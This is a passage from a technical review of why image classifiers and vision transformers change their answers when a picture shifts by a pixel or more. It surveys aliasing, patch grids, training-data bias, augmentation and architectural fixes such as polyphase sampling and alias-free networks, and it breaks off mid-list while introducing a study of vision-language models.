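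This doesn't contradict the aliasing explanation, because Ribeiro and Schön compared right answers with wrong ones and didn't look separately at answers that change when the image shifts. A network can be right about most pictures and still change its answer when they shift. They also found that crafted attacks increased aliasing only slightly, so aliasing is probably not the main weakness that these attacks exploit, and failures under one-pixel shifts are not simply a mild form of crafted attack.

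Aliasing should also affect a classifier's answer when an image is rotated or rescaled, since Simoncelli and colleagues extended shiftability to orientation and scale. They showed that a representation that subsamples both position and scale cannot be shiftable in both. Gruver and colleagues measured how fast a network's output changes as an image begins to shift, rotate or change size, and calculated how much each layer contributes. In ResNet-50, each layer's share was almost identical for all three, which they took as evidence that aliasing is the common cause. This evidence is indirect, because layers that amplify any disturbance would produce similar shares even if aliasing were not the cause.

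### The patch grid of a transformer

Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many systems, subsample in one large step at the start. They cut the picture into a grid of square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and use the same weights to turn each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is the same calculation as a convolution whose filter width and stride both equal the patch width.

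If the picture moves by one pixel while the grid stays put, every patch loses a line of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so all the tokens can change. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* that cyclically shifting a row of pixels produces as many different sets of tokens as there are pixels in a patch. Shifting the row by a whole patch gives the same tokens, one place further along. A picture cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels therefore has 256 possible alignments with the grid, and the model receives only one of them.

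Other parts of a transformer add to the problem. Most of these models add a code to each token that marks its position in the grid, so even a shift by a whole patch changes the tokens' values. Some also group the tokens into fixed windows or merge neighbouring ones, and Rojas-Gomez and colleagues show that both steps create further grids with the same weakness.

Researchers disagree about the remaining parts. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) lists the normalisation layers and the small networks that process each token as equivariant, whereas Michaeli and Soudry count both among the causes. The two classifications differ because they concern shifts of different sizes. These parts treat every token alike, so when the image shifts by a whole patch, their output shifts by the same amount. But a one-pixel shift is only a sixteenth of a patch, and nonlinear steps then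 cause the same problem as in the example with the spike.

Gruver and colleagues divided up the error in transformers and found that the step that makes the patches contributed the most, while the other nonlinear layers shared the rest about evenly. Although this step subsamples the image coarsely, they found no significant difference in steadiness between transformers and convolutional networks of the same accuracy across 410 trained models. The architecture determines which shifts are guaranteed to be harmless, but it evidently doesn't determine how much harm other shifts do after training.

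The position of the grid still matters in recent models. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, had DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 label every pixel of a picture with the grid in four positions, then realigned the outputs and averaged them. On one collection of photographs, this raised DINOv2's score, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, from 43.77% to 45.16%. Averaging several runs tends to help anyway, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the grid alone. On street scenes, DINOv3 scored 52.90% with one run, 53.22% with the average of four ordinary shifts and 53.53% with the average of the four grid positions.

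### What aliasing leaves unexplained

Image borders can reveal an object's position even without subsampling. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), a network with a single convolutional layer followed by global max-pooling learned to classify perfectly which part of the image a small patch was in, though by the usual argument such a network should be unable to detect position. A filter can make this possible by responding a few places to one side of the object. If the object is close to the border on that side, the response falls outside the image and is lost. In deep networks, the filters of many layers combine to cover large areas, so this can affect objects far from the border. The zeros that networks usually add around an image also reveal position, according to *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021).

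Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, found both aliasing and a broader effect of position. They cut 200 objects out of photographs, placed each at every possible position on a white background, and compared the outputs of the networks' final layers. As an object moved, the similarity between outputs rose and fell in a regular grid pattern, as expected from aliasing. In versions of the networks that blur before subsampling, the grid was faint or absent, but the outputs still drifted as the object moved across the picture. A simple classifier identified whether a large object was in the left or right half with 99.2% accuracy from ResNet-50's output, and 99.0% from the output of the version that blurs. Edges are a likely source of this information, though Lee and colleagues did not test that.

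Aliasing alone also doesn't explain why only some photographs change label under small shifts, since the same network subsamples them all in the same way. Part of the reason is that a small change in the scores changes the label only when the top scores are close. Subsampling is also less sensitive to shifts when neighbouring values in the feature maps are similar. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) gives the example of a row in which neighbours are equal in pairs, 2 2 3 3 1 1 2 2, where keeping every second value gives 2 3 1 2 in either alignment. How similar neighbouring values are depends on both the photograph and the filters the network has learned. Azulay and Weiss found that networks were much steadier on photographs that closely resembled their training pictures.

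## Why does training on shifted images not cure it?

Aliasing explains why a convolutional network's architecture doesn't make it invariant to shifts, but the network could still learn to be. Filters that respond mainly to low spatial frequencies would produce little aliasing, and training with random crops seems to favor such filters. Azulay and Weiss asked why this training isn't enough.

Azulay and Weiss answer that training rewards only correct labels on the training pictures, so a network can reach zero training error by ignoring shifts of only those pictures. They call a system fully invariant if it gives the same output for any pattern, however unfamiliar, and its shifted copy. A partially invariant system ignores shifts only in patterns that resemble its training examples. A classifier that used only the strengths of the waves that make up a picture would be fully invariant, since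 a cyclic shift changes only their phases.

### Photographer's bias

The usefulness of partial invariance depends on how varied the training pictures are. Photographs tend to show objects centred, large and in usual poses, which is called photographer's bias. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes by hand in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and plotted their positions and the distance between them. Almost every picture was a close-up with the dog's face in the middle. They also tested all the ImageNet categories with a chi-squared test, which checks whether counts depart from an expected pattern, and concluded that ImageNet is extremely biased in where objects appear and how large they are.

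Random cropping can't fully correct this. It cuts out part of a photograph and resizes it to fill the input, which can shift or enlarge a terrier but never makes it smaller relative to the frame. The training images therefore include many shifted close-ups but almost no images of a small dog in a corner.

This fits the earlier finding that networks change their answers more often when the embedded photograph is smaller. But shrinking a photograph also removes detail, and the black area around it is unfamiliar to the networks.

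Azulay and Weiss therefore ran a test with ordinary crops. For each of 1,000 random validation photographs, they found the ten training pictures whose outputs from ResNet-50's global pooling layer correlated most strongly with the photograph's own. The average of the ten correlations is the photograph's typicality. A close-up of a dog's face scores high, while the same dog at a distance among other objects scores low. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but the probability of a change approached 0.3 for the least typical. The three networks tested gave similar results, as we would expect if the cause were the training pictures they shared.

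This correlation has another possible explanation. The network may be less confident about a distant dog among other objects, which makes its label easier to change. Two findings suggest that this isn't the full explanation. The score of the top class also changed more for atypical photographs, so the changed labels weren't all near-ties. A network's confidence also seemed to predict the label changes less well than typicality did.

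### Training on more shifts and rotations

Azulay and Weiss tested this more directly by training three copies of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10: one without data augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures), one on pictures randomly shrunk and moved around a black background, and one on pictures randomly enlarged and cropped. Augmentation made the networks steadier mainly within the range of transformations they had trained on. Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that either augmented network had learned to ignore shifts in general.

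Engstrom and colleagues tried the same remedy on ImageNet, with shifts and rotations. They trained ResNet-50 in several ways and tested it on the transformations described earlier:

| Training | Unaltered picture | Random shift and rotation | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst of all 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without random crops | 70.81% | 59.09% | 45.17% | 34.17% | 16.52% |
| Standard, with random crops | 75.96% | 63.39% | 60.42% | 44.98% | 31.42% |
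| Random shifts and rotations added | 65.96% | 68.60% | 45.72% | 47.25% | 32.90% |
| Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 61.18% | 61.06% | 52.76% |

Worst-case accuracy is almost twice as high with random cropping as without it. But adding random shifts and rotations raised worst-case accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 10 points. The network was then more accurate on transformed pictures than on unaltered ones, which suggests that what it had learned depended on how its training pictures looked. The same method worked much better on simpler pictures, raising worst-case accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.02% to 95.79% on MNIST.

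Partial invariance doesn't fully explain the ImageNet result, because the network was trained on exactly the range of transformations used in the test. Another likely reason is that ordinary training reduces average error, and failures on a few transformations add little to that average but are enough to fail the worst-case test.

Worst-of-10 training targets those failures. Each time a picture comes up, the software draws ten random transformations of it, and the network learns only from the one with the highest error. Training takes about six times as long, but worst-case accuracy rises to 52.76% with no loss on unaltered pictures. Engstrom and colleagues then applied several milder random transformations to each test picture and took a vote among the network's answers, which raised worst-case accuracy to 56.45%. Voting also raised the worst-case accuracy of the network with standard training,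 from 31.42% to 40.21%.

Worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under the worst rotation by 16 points, but under the worst shift by less than one point. The shifts in the test were 12 pixels apart, so we can't tell from these results whether such training prevents label changes after a one-pixel shift.

Training against crafted attacks on individual pixels, a common defence, gave little or no protection against shifts and rotations. On MNIST it reduced worst-case accuracy under these changes from 26.02% to 1.20%. On CIFAR-10 it raised worst-case accuracy only from 2.80% to 6.02%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 12 points. Engstrom and colleagues did not test this defence on ImageNet. They concluded that the two weaknesses are largely independent, so findings about crafted pixel attacks don't automatically apply to shifts and rotations.

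### Learning where things are

Training may even reward a network for using position. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* points out that photographs tend to show sofas at the bottom and sky at the top, so an object's position is a clue to its label.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether the feature maps of networks trained on ImageNet contain position information. They froze each network and trained one small extra layer to turn its feature maps into an image that brightens steadily from left to right, whatever the photograph shows. The correlation with the correct image was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the extra layer worked directly from the photograph. The networks' correlations were even higher when the input was plain white, so the position information can't have come from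 the scene.

Much of this position information came from the zeros that networks add around the picture. When Islam and colleagues removed this padding from VGG16, the correlation fell to 0.38. A larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, concludes that a network can't encode position at all without padding. That seems too strong, given the remaining 0.38 and an experiment in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. In that experiment, a small network learned to tell whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, one order always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. When the test swapped these heights, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 8.4% with the usual padding, and from 100% to 0.2% with none. Without padding, the filters cover pixels near the edge fewer times than pixels in the middle, which also reveals position. With padding wide enough for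 every filter weight to pass over every pixel, accuracy was 89.7% whether or not the heights were swapped.

On a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the wider padding raised ResNet-50's consistency under diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels from 90.21% to 91.36%. Judging roughly from this gain, learned position seems to cause only a small part of the label changes on real photographs. It better explains outputs that drift as an object crosses the picture than a sudden jump after one pixel, since a one-pixel shift barely changes an object's position.

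VGG16 also depends on position because its last layers have separate weights for each place in the final feature maps. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced most of these layers with global average pooling, and the average accuracy lost over shifts of up to 50 pixels fell from 9 to 6 percentage points. They argue that building invariance into the network is better than data augmentation, but they compared versions of the network rather than ways of training it.

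### Evidence that networks can learn invariance

Biscione and Bowers tested whether networks can recognise an object in a place where they have never seen it. They trained networks on small pictures at the left edge of a black canvas, then showed them the same pictures all over it. VGG16 recognised 84% of handwritten letters if it had already trained on ImageNet, but only 5% if it started from random weights, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing. ImageNet's photographs look nothing like white letters on black, so the network must have learned something about position that carried over to unfamiliar objects.

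This counts against the strictest version of Azulay and Weiss's account. It also weakens one argument that networks are unlike people. Biscione and Bowers note that people also come to an experiment with long visual experience, so a network with random weights is a poor comparison.

However, when Biscione and Bowers showed VGG16 some letters all over the canvas but kept others in one quarter of it, the network did not become fully invariant to the position of the confined letters. Further training with objects in one place also weakened invariance that networks had already learned, reducing their recognition of a set of rendered 3D objects across the canvas from at least 95% to about 80%.

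Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, found a similar limit for rotation. They trained networks on handwritten digits in eight orientations but left out the upright view of one digit. Convolutional networks and transformers both did much worse on that missing view, even though the training set included every other digit upright. Perin and Deny's mathematical analysis of idealised, infinitely wide networks showed that these succeed when the classes are distinct enough and the training views close enough together for the missing view to resemble its neighbours. The networks don't learn from the other digits that turning a digit leaves its identity unchanged. This supports Azulay and Weiss's view that networks generalise to new pictures through their similarity to training pictures.

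The best counterevidence comes from *Generalization to translation shifts* (Gunasekar, 2022), in which networks learned to cope with larger shifts than they had trained on. Gunasekar placed CIFAR-10 pictures in the middle of a larger canvas and trained networks with random shifts of at most four pixels. When she tested one version of ResNet-18 with shifts of up to eight pixels in each direction, its accuracy stayed between 95.63% and 95.96%. Without augmentation, it had dropped from 91.48% to 87.97%. Even training shifts of a single pixel made convolutional networks almost equally accurate everywhere on the canvas.

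Gunasekar criticises Azulay and Weiss for training networks on ordinary pictures and testing them on padded, shrunken ones. She used the same padding and scale in training and testing. This isolates the effect of position, but it also makes the test pictures similar to the training pictures in all other respects, and partial invariance should work best on such pictures. She also measured average accuracy, which can hide label changes. And she enlarged the pictures more than fourfold before feeding them to the networks, so a shift of one original pixel became a shift of almost five, and the pictures contained little fine detail to alias. Her results show that a little augmentation can prevent a loss of accuracy when objects move, but not that it stops labels changing after a one-pixel shift.

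Studies disagree about how far learned invariance extends to unfamiliar pictures. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) found that augmentation kept outputs steady on pictures like the training data but could fail to do so on others, while *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that invariance to rotation carried over somewhat. In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025), two-layer networks trained on MNIST were almost as invariant on a very different dataset. Those networks are tiny, however, and the same experiments suggest that invariance is harder to learn in networks with more parameters. *SEIS* (2026) measured invariance inside deeper networks under shifts, rotations and similar transformations. Augmentation raised the deepest layer's score from about 0.28 to 0.41, still far from complete invariance.

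A network can also give the right answer without being invariant internally. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) reports that networks trained with augmentation remained accurate on transformed pictures and gave fairly stable probabilities, but the raw scores used to compute those probabilities still varied a lot. Penalizing this variation during training made the networks about as stable as ones with the invariance built into their architecture.

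## Can a redesigned network be made indifferent to shifts?

Building invariance into a network can guarantee that it holds even for pictures unlike the training pictures, which training cannot do. The available methods range from a simple blur, which guarantees nothing, to networks that provably give the same answer after any cyclic shift. The stronger methods generally take more computation, and most of their guarantees fail when the camera moves.

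### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang split each max-pooling layer into its two operations and put a blur between them. The network takes the maximum of every overlapping pair, blurs the result, and then keeps every second value. For a convolution with stride, the network applies the filter at every position, then applies the ReLU and the blur, and then subsamples. The blur replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Zhang tried the weights [1, 1], [1, 2, 1] and [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], with each set divided by its sum and applied along both rows and columns.

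In his earlier example, subsampling the row 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 gave a sum of 2 or 4, depending on the alignment. If the network first blurs that row with the weights 1 2 1, the two alignments give 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which both add up to 3.

On ImageNet, Zhang compared the labels given to two randomly shifted crops of the same picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave both crops the same label 89.2% of the time, and the three blurs raised this by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, with the widest blur helping most. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is surprising because a blur discards detail. Doubling the number of layers raised consistency by 0.6 points and accuracy by 1.2. The blurs add a modest amount of computation. In a small VGG network, the widest one he timed slowed classification by about 12%.

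The blur also helped with rotation and rescaling. On the picture sequences from Hendrycks and Dietterich, the widest blur tested on ImageNet reduced ResNet-50's label changes by 22% under shifts and by about 17% under rotation or rescaling. This fits the idea that aliasing contributes to all three kinds of failure. But label changes under random noise also fell by about 12%, so the blur seems to make the network's labels more stable in general.

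Zhang also let training adjust the blur weights. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed the same, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-weight blur, presumably because training rewards correct labels and not consistency.

Azulay and Weiss retested three of Zhang's blurred networks and found only a small improvement. A one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time when they embedded a small picture in a black background. With ordinary crops, the blurred networks' labels were stable on typical photographs but still changed up to 20% of the time on the least typical ones. Azulay and Weiss blamed the nonlinear steps that follow the blur. Another possible reason is that Zhang left the first strided convolution in ResNet unblurred, because applying it at full resolution would have taken too much computation.

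### Letting the picture choose the grid

Chaman and Dokmanić took a different approach, which doesn't need a blur. In the row 0 3 0 1, ordinary subsampling keeps the first and third values, 0 0. A cyclic shift of one place to the right turns the row into 1 0 3 0, and subsampling then keeps 1 3. Whether subsampling keeps or loses both nonzero values therefore depends on a one-place shift.

Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, compares the two possible grids, one containing the first and third values and the other the second and fourth. It keeps the grid with the larger norm, which is the square root of the sum of the grid's squared values. For the original row, the grids are 0 0 and 3 1, with norms of 0 and √10, so it keeps 3 1. For the shifted row, the grids are 1 3 and 0 0, so it keeps 1 3.

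The two results contain the same numbers, cyclically shifted by one place, so a later ReLU cannot make their sums differ, although it can after a blur. If the later layers follow the same rule and the network ends with global pooling, the final answer is also the same. Aliasing still occurs with this method, but it affects the original and the shifted picture in the same way.

In two dimensions, keeping every second row and column can produce four different grids, and the method picks the same one for all the feature maps in a layer. A tie between two grids with equal norms could leave the choice undecided, but this affected at most ten of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures.

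The guarantee comes from the architecture, so it holds even before training. It also holds for unfamiliar pictures, as Chaman and Dokmanić showed by training versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and turning the test pictures upside down. This reduced consistency under cyclic shifts from 98.2% to 89.2% for a blurred network, and from 97.8% to 84.9% for a network trained on shifted pictures. The network with polyphase sampling stayed 100% consistent, although its accuracy fell to about 45%, so it gave many pictures the same wrong label at every shift. This network is fully invariant in Azulay and Weiss's sense, but only to cyclic shifts by whole pixels.

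On ordinary ImageNet pictures, polyphase sampling raised ResNet-18's consistency under cyclic shifts from 80.4% to 100%, compared with 87.9% for the widest blur. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. The training data included no shifted pictures, which probably made the built-in invariance more useful.

The choice of the largest norm is somewhat arbitrary, because many rules can pick the same grid before and after a shift, which is what invariance requires. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, replaced this rule with a small network that learns to score the grids. The network applies the same weights to every grid and averages over all positions, so a cyclic shift changes the order of the grids but not their scores. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 67.05% to 67.39%. In a larger network, the learned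 rule chose the grid with the largest norm only about 21% of the time, less than the 25% expected from a random choice among four.

### Shifts of a fraction of a pixel

A moving camera rarely shifts the image by a whole number of pixels. If the row 0 3 0 1 shifts by half a pixel and each new value is the average of two neighbours, the result is 1.5 1.5 0.5 0.5. Both grids now contain 1.5 0.5, so no selection rule can recover the 3 1 that the network kept before the shift.

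To handle shifts, *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) treats each feature map as samples of a smooth curve. It redesigns ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, so that each step produces the same curve wherever the samples fall. The subsampling layers apply an almost ideal blur by splitting the map into waves, removing those too fine for the smaller map to represent, and reassembling the rest.

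The nonlinear steps are harder to repair. A ReLU puts sharp corners in a curve, and a corner contains waves of unlimited frequency, so some aliasing remains however finely the network samples the result. Michaeli and colleagues therefore used a polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², whose coefficients the network learns. Squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency, since

cos²(ωt) = 1/2 + (1/2) cos(2ωt).

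The network increases the resolution of the map by interpolation, applies the polynomial, removes the frequencies that are too high for the original resolution to represent, and reduces the map to its original size.

The normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a network within a convenient range, also had to change. ConvNeXt scales each position of a map separately, which is another nonlinear step, so the alias-free version applies one scale to the whole layer.

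The resulting network gave each image the same label after every cyclic shift tested, whether by whole or half pixels. The ordinary ConvNeXt was 94.8% consistent for whole-pixel shifts and 92.0% for half-pixel shifts. Polyphase sampling was almost 100% consistent for whole-pixel shifts but only 93.2% for half-pixel shifts.

Michaeli and colleagues made their changes one at a time, which helps identify the cause. With the new blur, polynomial and normalisation in place, consistency was 97.0%. It reached 100% when they also increased the resolution around the nonlinear steps, so the remaining label changes under cyclic shifts had come from aliasing in those steps, as Azulay and Weiss had argued.

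Accuracy fell from 82.12% to 81.04%, and Michaeli and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the new normalisation. The last change, which made the network fully invariant to cyclic shifts, raised accuracy from 80.66% to 81.04%. At least on ImageNet, the invariance itself seems to do little harm to accuracy, though Azulay and Weiss had worried that full invariance might reduce it on photographs in which position is informative.

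### An alias-free transformer

Michaeli and Soudry applied the same approach to XCiT, a vision transformer. Cutting the picture into 16-by-16 patches, the usual first step, would require a blur strong enough to remove most fine detail. They instead shrank the picture in several smaller steps, with a weaker blur before each. They also removed the position codes, a change that slightly improved accuracy when they tested it alone.

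Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, needs a different solution. Standard attention compares every token with every other token and uses a softmax to turn the comparisons into weights. When the image shifts by part of a patch, the token values change, and the softmax's new output is not a shifted version of its earlier output.

XCiT compares channels instead of tokens. A channel consists of the numbers at one place in every token's list, so it forms a map of the whole picture. XCiT calculates two sets of channels, K and Q, and compares channel i of K with channel j of Q by the sum

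Σₙ Kᵢ(n) Qⱼ(n),

where n runs over all token positions. When the picture shifts cyclically, both channels move together, so the sum stays the same. For a whole-token shift this is obvious, because the sum contains the same products in a different order. Michaeli and Soudry prove it for fractional shifts too, provided that there is no aliasing. A softmax can then turn these sums into weights without spoiling the invariance, and the network uses the weights to combine whole channels, so the output moves with the input.

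They kept XCiT's usual nonlinear function, a smooth relative of the ReLU, because the polynomial made the network much less accurate. They did increase the resolution around it, which removes most of the aliasing but not all. The results for XCiT-Small on ImageNet, under cyclic shifts, were as follows:

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel steps | Training time |
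|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The worst-case test used every combination of shifts up to three pixels in each direction, in half-pixel steps. The alias-free version lost less than one point of accuracy in this test, while the unmodified one lost more than ten. Its main drawback is that it took seven times as long to train. Michaeli and Soudry attribute this mostly to the conversions between pixels and waves, which current graphics processors handle inefficiently.

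### When new pixels enter the picture

These guarantees are for cyclic shifts. A crop shift brings in new pixels, and even one new value can change which grid polyphase sampling selects. Suppose the scene is 0 3 0 1 4 and the camera's frame holds four values. The first frame is 0 3 0 1, and the method keeps 3 1. When the camera moves one place right, the frame becomes 3 0 1 4. The grids are now 3 1, with a norm of about 3.2, and 0 4, with a norm of 4, so the method keeps 0 4. The later layers receive completely different values, although three of the four pixels were in the first frame.

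The proofs for alias-free networks also hold only if the picture wraps around, so that its left edge is next to its right edge and the picture repeats endlessly. A cyclic shift moves this repeating pattern without altering it, but a crop shift changes the pattern. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that small differences at the edges can grow and spread from layer to layer and destroy invariance, even in a network without subsampling.

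On CIFAR-10, with ordinary zero padding and random crops, a ResNet-50 with polyphase sampling had a consistency of 95.2%, compared with 90.4% for the unmodified network and 94.7% for the one with the widest blur. On ImageNet, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with a blur had a consistency of 90.91% under crop shifts, which are more realistic than cyclic shifts. Adding their learned grid selection, which gives perfect consistency under cyclic shifts, raised this to only 91.43%.

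Alias-free networks kept more of their advantage. Michaeli and colleagues tested every crop shift of up to ten pixels in each direction. Their network's worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points higher than that of ConvNeXt with the same wrap-around padding, and 2 points higher than that of ConvNeXt with polyphase sampling. Michaeli and Soudry tested crop shifts of up to six pixels, and fractional shifts of up to one pixel made with bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels. In both tests, the alias-free transformer had better worst-case accuracy than the unmodified XCiT, the polyphase version and three other transformers. None of the proofs covers crop shifts or bilinear fractional shifts, so the evidence for these improvements is only experimental.

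### Choosing which part of the picture to classify

Shifman and Weiss found a way to give a guarantee for crop shifts without changing the network at all. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, looks for the same part of the scene each time and gives only that part to the classifier. It works as follows:

1. Slide a small window over every position in the picture and calculate a score from the pixels inside it.
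2. Discard any window at the edge of the search area, and any window that does not score higher than its eight neighbours.
3. Classify the contents of the remaining window with the highest score.

If the camera moves slightly, most of the windows still have the same contents and therefore the same scores. The network receives the same input unless the winning window has left the frame or a new one has a higher score.

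The score doesn't need to identify the object, and two versions of it require no training. One multiplies the pixels by fixed random weights, adds up the products and keeps only the remainder from a modulo operation. The other uses a filter that responds to large light or dark blobs.

For a picture 224 pixels wide and a window 140 pixels wide, the window has 224 − 140 + 1 = 85 possible positions in each direction. Consider the original picture and all its one-pixel crop shifts, including diagonal ones. Together they contain 87 window positions in each direction, of which 83 appear in every version. If the highest score is equally likely to be at any of these positions, the probability that it lies in the shared area is

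(83/87)² ≈ 0.91.

In that case every version of the picture leads to the same window, and no one-pixel shift can change the answer. For a picture of width n, a window of width k and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the general lower bound is

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

The bound depends on the assumption about where the highest score falls, and real photographs and scoring rules satisfy it only approximately. But the bound also counts every change of window as a failure, though a good classifier will often give both windows the same label. In tests with ConvNeXt-T, a small version of ConvNeXt, 97.7% of images kept their label under every one-pixel crop shift, up from 89.8% without the method. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the bound is 42%, but the measured figure was 82.6%.

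However, the classifier receives less of the picture, and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 73.3% for ConvNeXt-T, but only from 84.1% to 82.7% for the larger DINOv2. A larger window preserves more of the picture but weakens the guarantee. With a 224-pixel window, the classifier's usual input size, in a 256-pixel picture, the bound falls to (31/35)², or about 78%.

Shifman and Weiss also made a cyclic version, which lets the window wrap around the image's edges. It guarantees the same answer after any cyclic shift by whole pixels, and DINOv2's accuracy with it was 83.9%. Neither version has a guarantee for fractional shifts. The classifier is still as sensitive to shifts as before, so crop selection helps someone who needs steady answers but reveals little about why shifts change a network's answers.

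### Doing without subsampling

The simplest repair in principle is to keep every value, as Azulay and Weiss did in their small CIFAR-10 network, but the later layers then have to process much larger maps. Zhang estimates that in VGG this multiplies the computation for the second to fifth blocks of layers by 4, 16, 64 and 256 respectively. The network could instead classify every shifted version of a picture and combine the answers, but a 32-by-32 picture would require 1,024 runs.

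Even this would not guarantee the same answer after a crop shift. In Azulay and Weiss's test, the whole photograph stayed in view against a plain background. When the frame shows only part of a scene, shifting it brings in new content at the edge, which can still affect the result.

### How much of the problem is aliasing?

Shifman and Weiss also tested the alias-free version of ConvNeXt on crop shifts. A random one-pixel shift changed the label it gave to about 1% of images, compared with 3.9% for ConvNeXt-T. With nine-pixel shifts, the labels changed for 3.4% and 7.2% of images, respectively. The redesign removed about three quarters of the label changes for one-pixel shifts and about half for nine-pixel shifts, which bring in more new content.

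Part of this improvement may have come from the padding. Michaeli and colleagues found that the original ConvNeXt, which pads its maps with zeros, was less robust to crop shifts than the same network with wrap-around padding. The comparison by Shifman and Weiss therefore probably overstates the effect of removing aliasing. The step-by-step results for cyclic shifts are better evidence that aliasing causes label changes, but they don't establish exactly what share of the changes it causes when a real camera moves.

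Comparing only labels also misses some of the remaining sensitivity. Shifman and Weiss used the list of numbers each network computes from a picture before assigning a label to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. At least one of the one-pixel crop shifts changed the closest match for 41% of images with the ordinary ConvNeXt-T and for 10% with the alias-free network.

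## Do transformers and vision-language models still change their answers?

The closest-match test also produced the best-known figure about newer models. In their abstract, Shifman and Weiss report that a one-pixel shift can significantly change how state-of-the-art models represent about 40% of test images. It would be easy to read this as the share of images that get a new label, but labels changed far less often. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that keep the object in view in every crop, and their results for one-pixel crop shifts were as follows:

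| Model | Same label, random shift | Same label, every shift | Same closest match, random shift | Same closest match, every shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |

The 40% comes from the last column, where at least one of the one-pixel shifts changed the closest match for 37.6% of images with DINOv2 and 43.0% with OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion pictures paired with text. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only 2.4% of images.

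A changed closest match is also weaker evidence of a failure than a changed label. All 1,300 candidates belong to the same class, so the model may pick a different photograph of a golf ball. If several candidates are almost equally similar to the picture, a tiny difference determines which comes first. The result matters most to people who use these models to search for similar pictures.

### What scale improved

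DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of pictures, changed its label less than half as often as ResNet-50. The size of the collection can't be the only reason, because OpenCLIP was also trained on a huge collection and changed its label about as often as ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, was slightly steadier than DINOv2 on all four measures.

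Label stability followed accuracy more closely. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L were about 84% accurate, ResNet-50 77% and OpenCLIP 69%. OpenCLIP's figure is not quite comparable, because Shifman and Weiss tested its accuracy by comparing each picture with its nearest neighbours and used a trained classifier for the other three. OpenCLIP kept its closest match more often than ResNet-50, so training on more data may have made the representation more stable but not the labels.

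A model's labels can also become more stable without the model becoming more accurate. Michaeli and Soudry's alias-free redesign of the transformer XCiT-Nano kept the same label after 99.2% of random cyclic shifts, up from 83.7% for the original, while accuracy stayed at about 70%.

None of the models in the table is close to invariant. DINOv2's label changed for 16% of images under at least one shift of up to nine pixels, and OpenCLIP's changed for 35%. The patch grid probably causes some of these changes. When Shifman and Weiss slid the crop across a photograph of a black widow spider, DINOv2's score for the correct label rose and fell repeatedly, which they attributed to the model's division of the image into separate patches.

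The grid also affects tasks other than naming an object. When Ercan averaged the outputs from four grid positions, DINOv3's error in estimating distances fell by about 3.5%. Accuracy at finding the same point in two pictures rose from 24.4% to 28.2% for DINOv2 and from 39.0% to 40.0% for DINOv3. Here too, part of the gain may come from averaging itself.

*What DINO saw* (2026) reports how well DINOv2's features can be used to label every pixel of a photograph. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.762 for unaltered pictures and 0.760 after a cyclic shift, though such an average can hide changes in the labels of individual pixels. Rotating the pictures by a quarter turn reduced the overlap to 0.456.

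### Questions about shifted pictures

Vision-language models generally use a vision transformer to process the picture and a language model to write the answer. In their study of November 2025, Rosenfeld and colleagues gave such models 27 altered versions of each picture:

- eight cyclic shifts to the left or right, by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels
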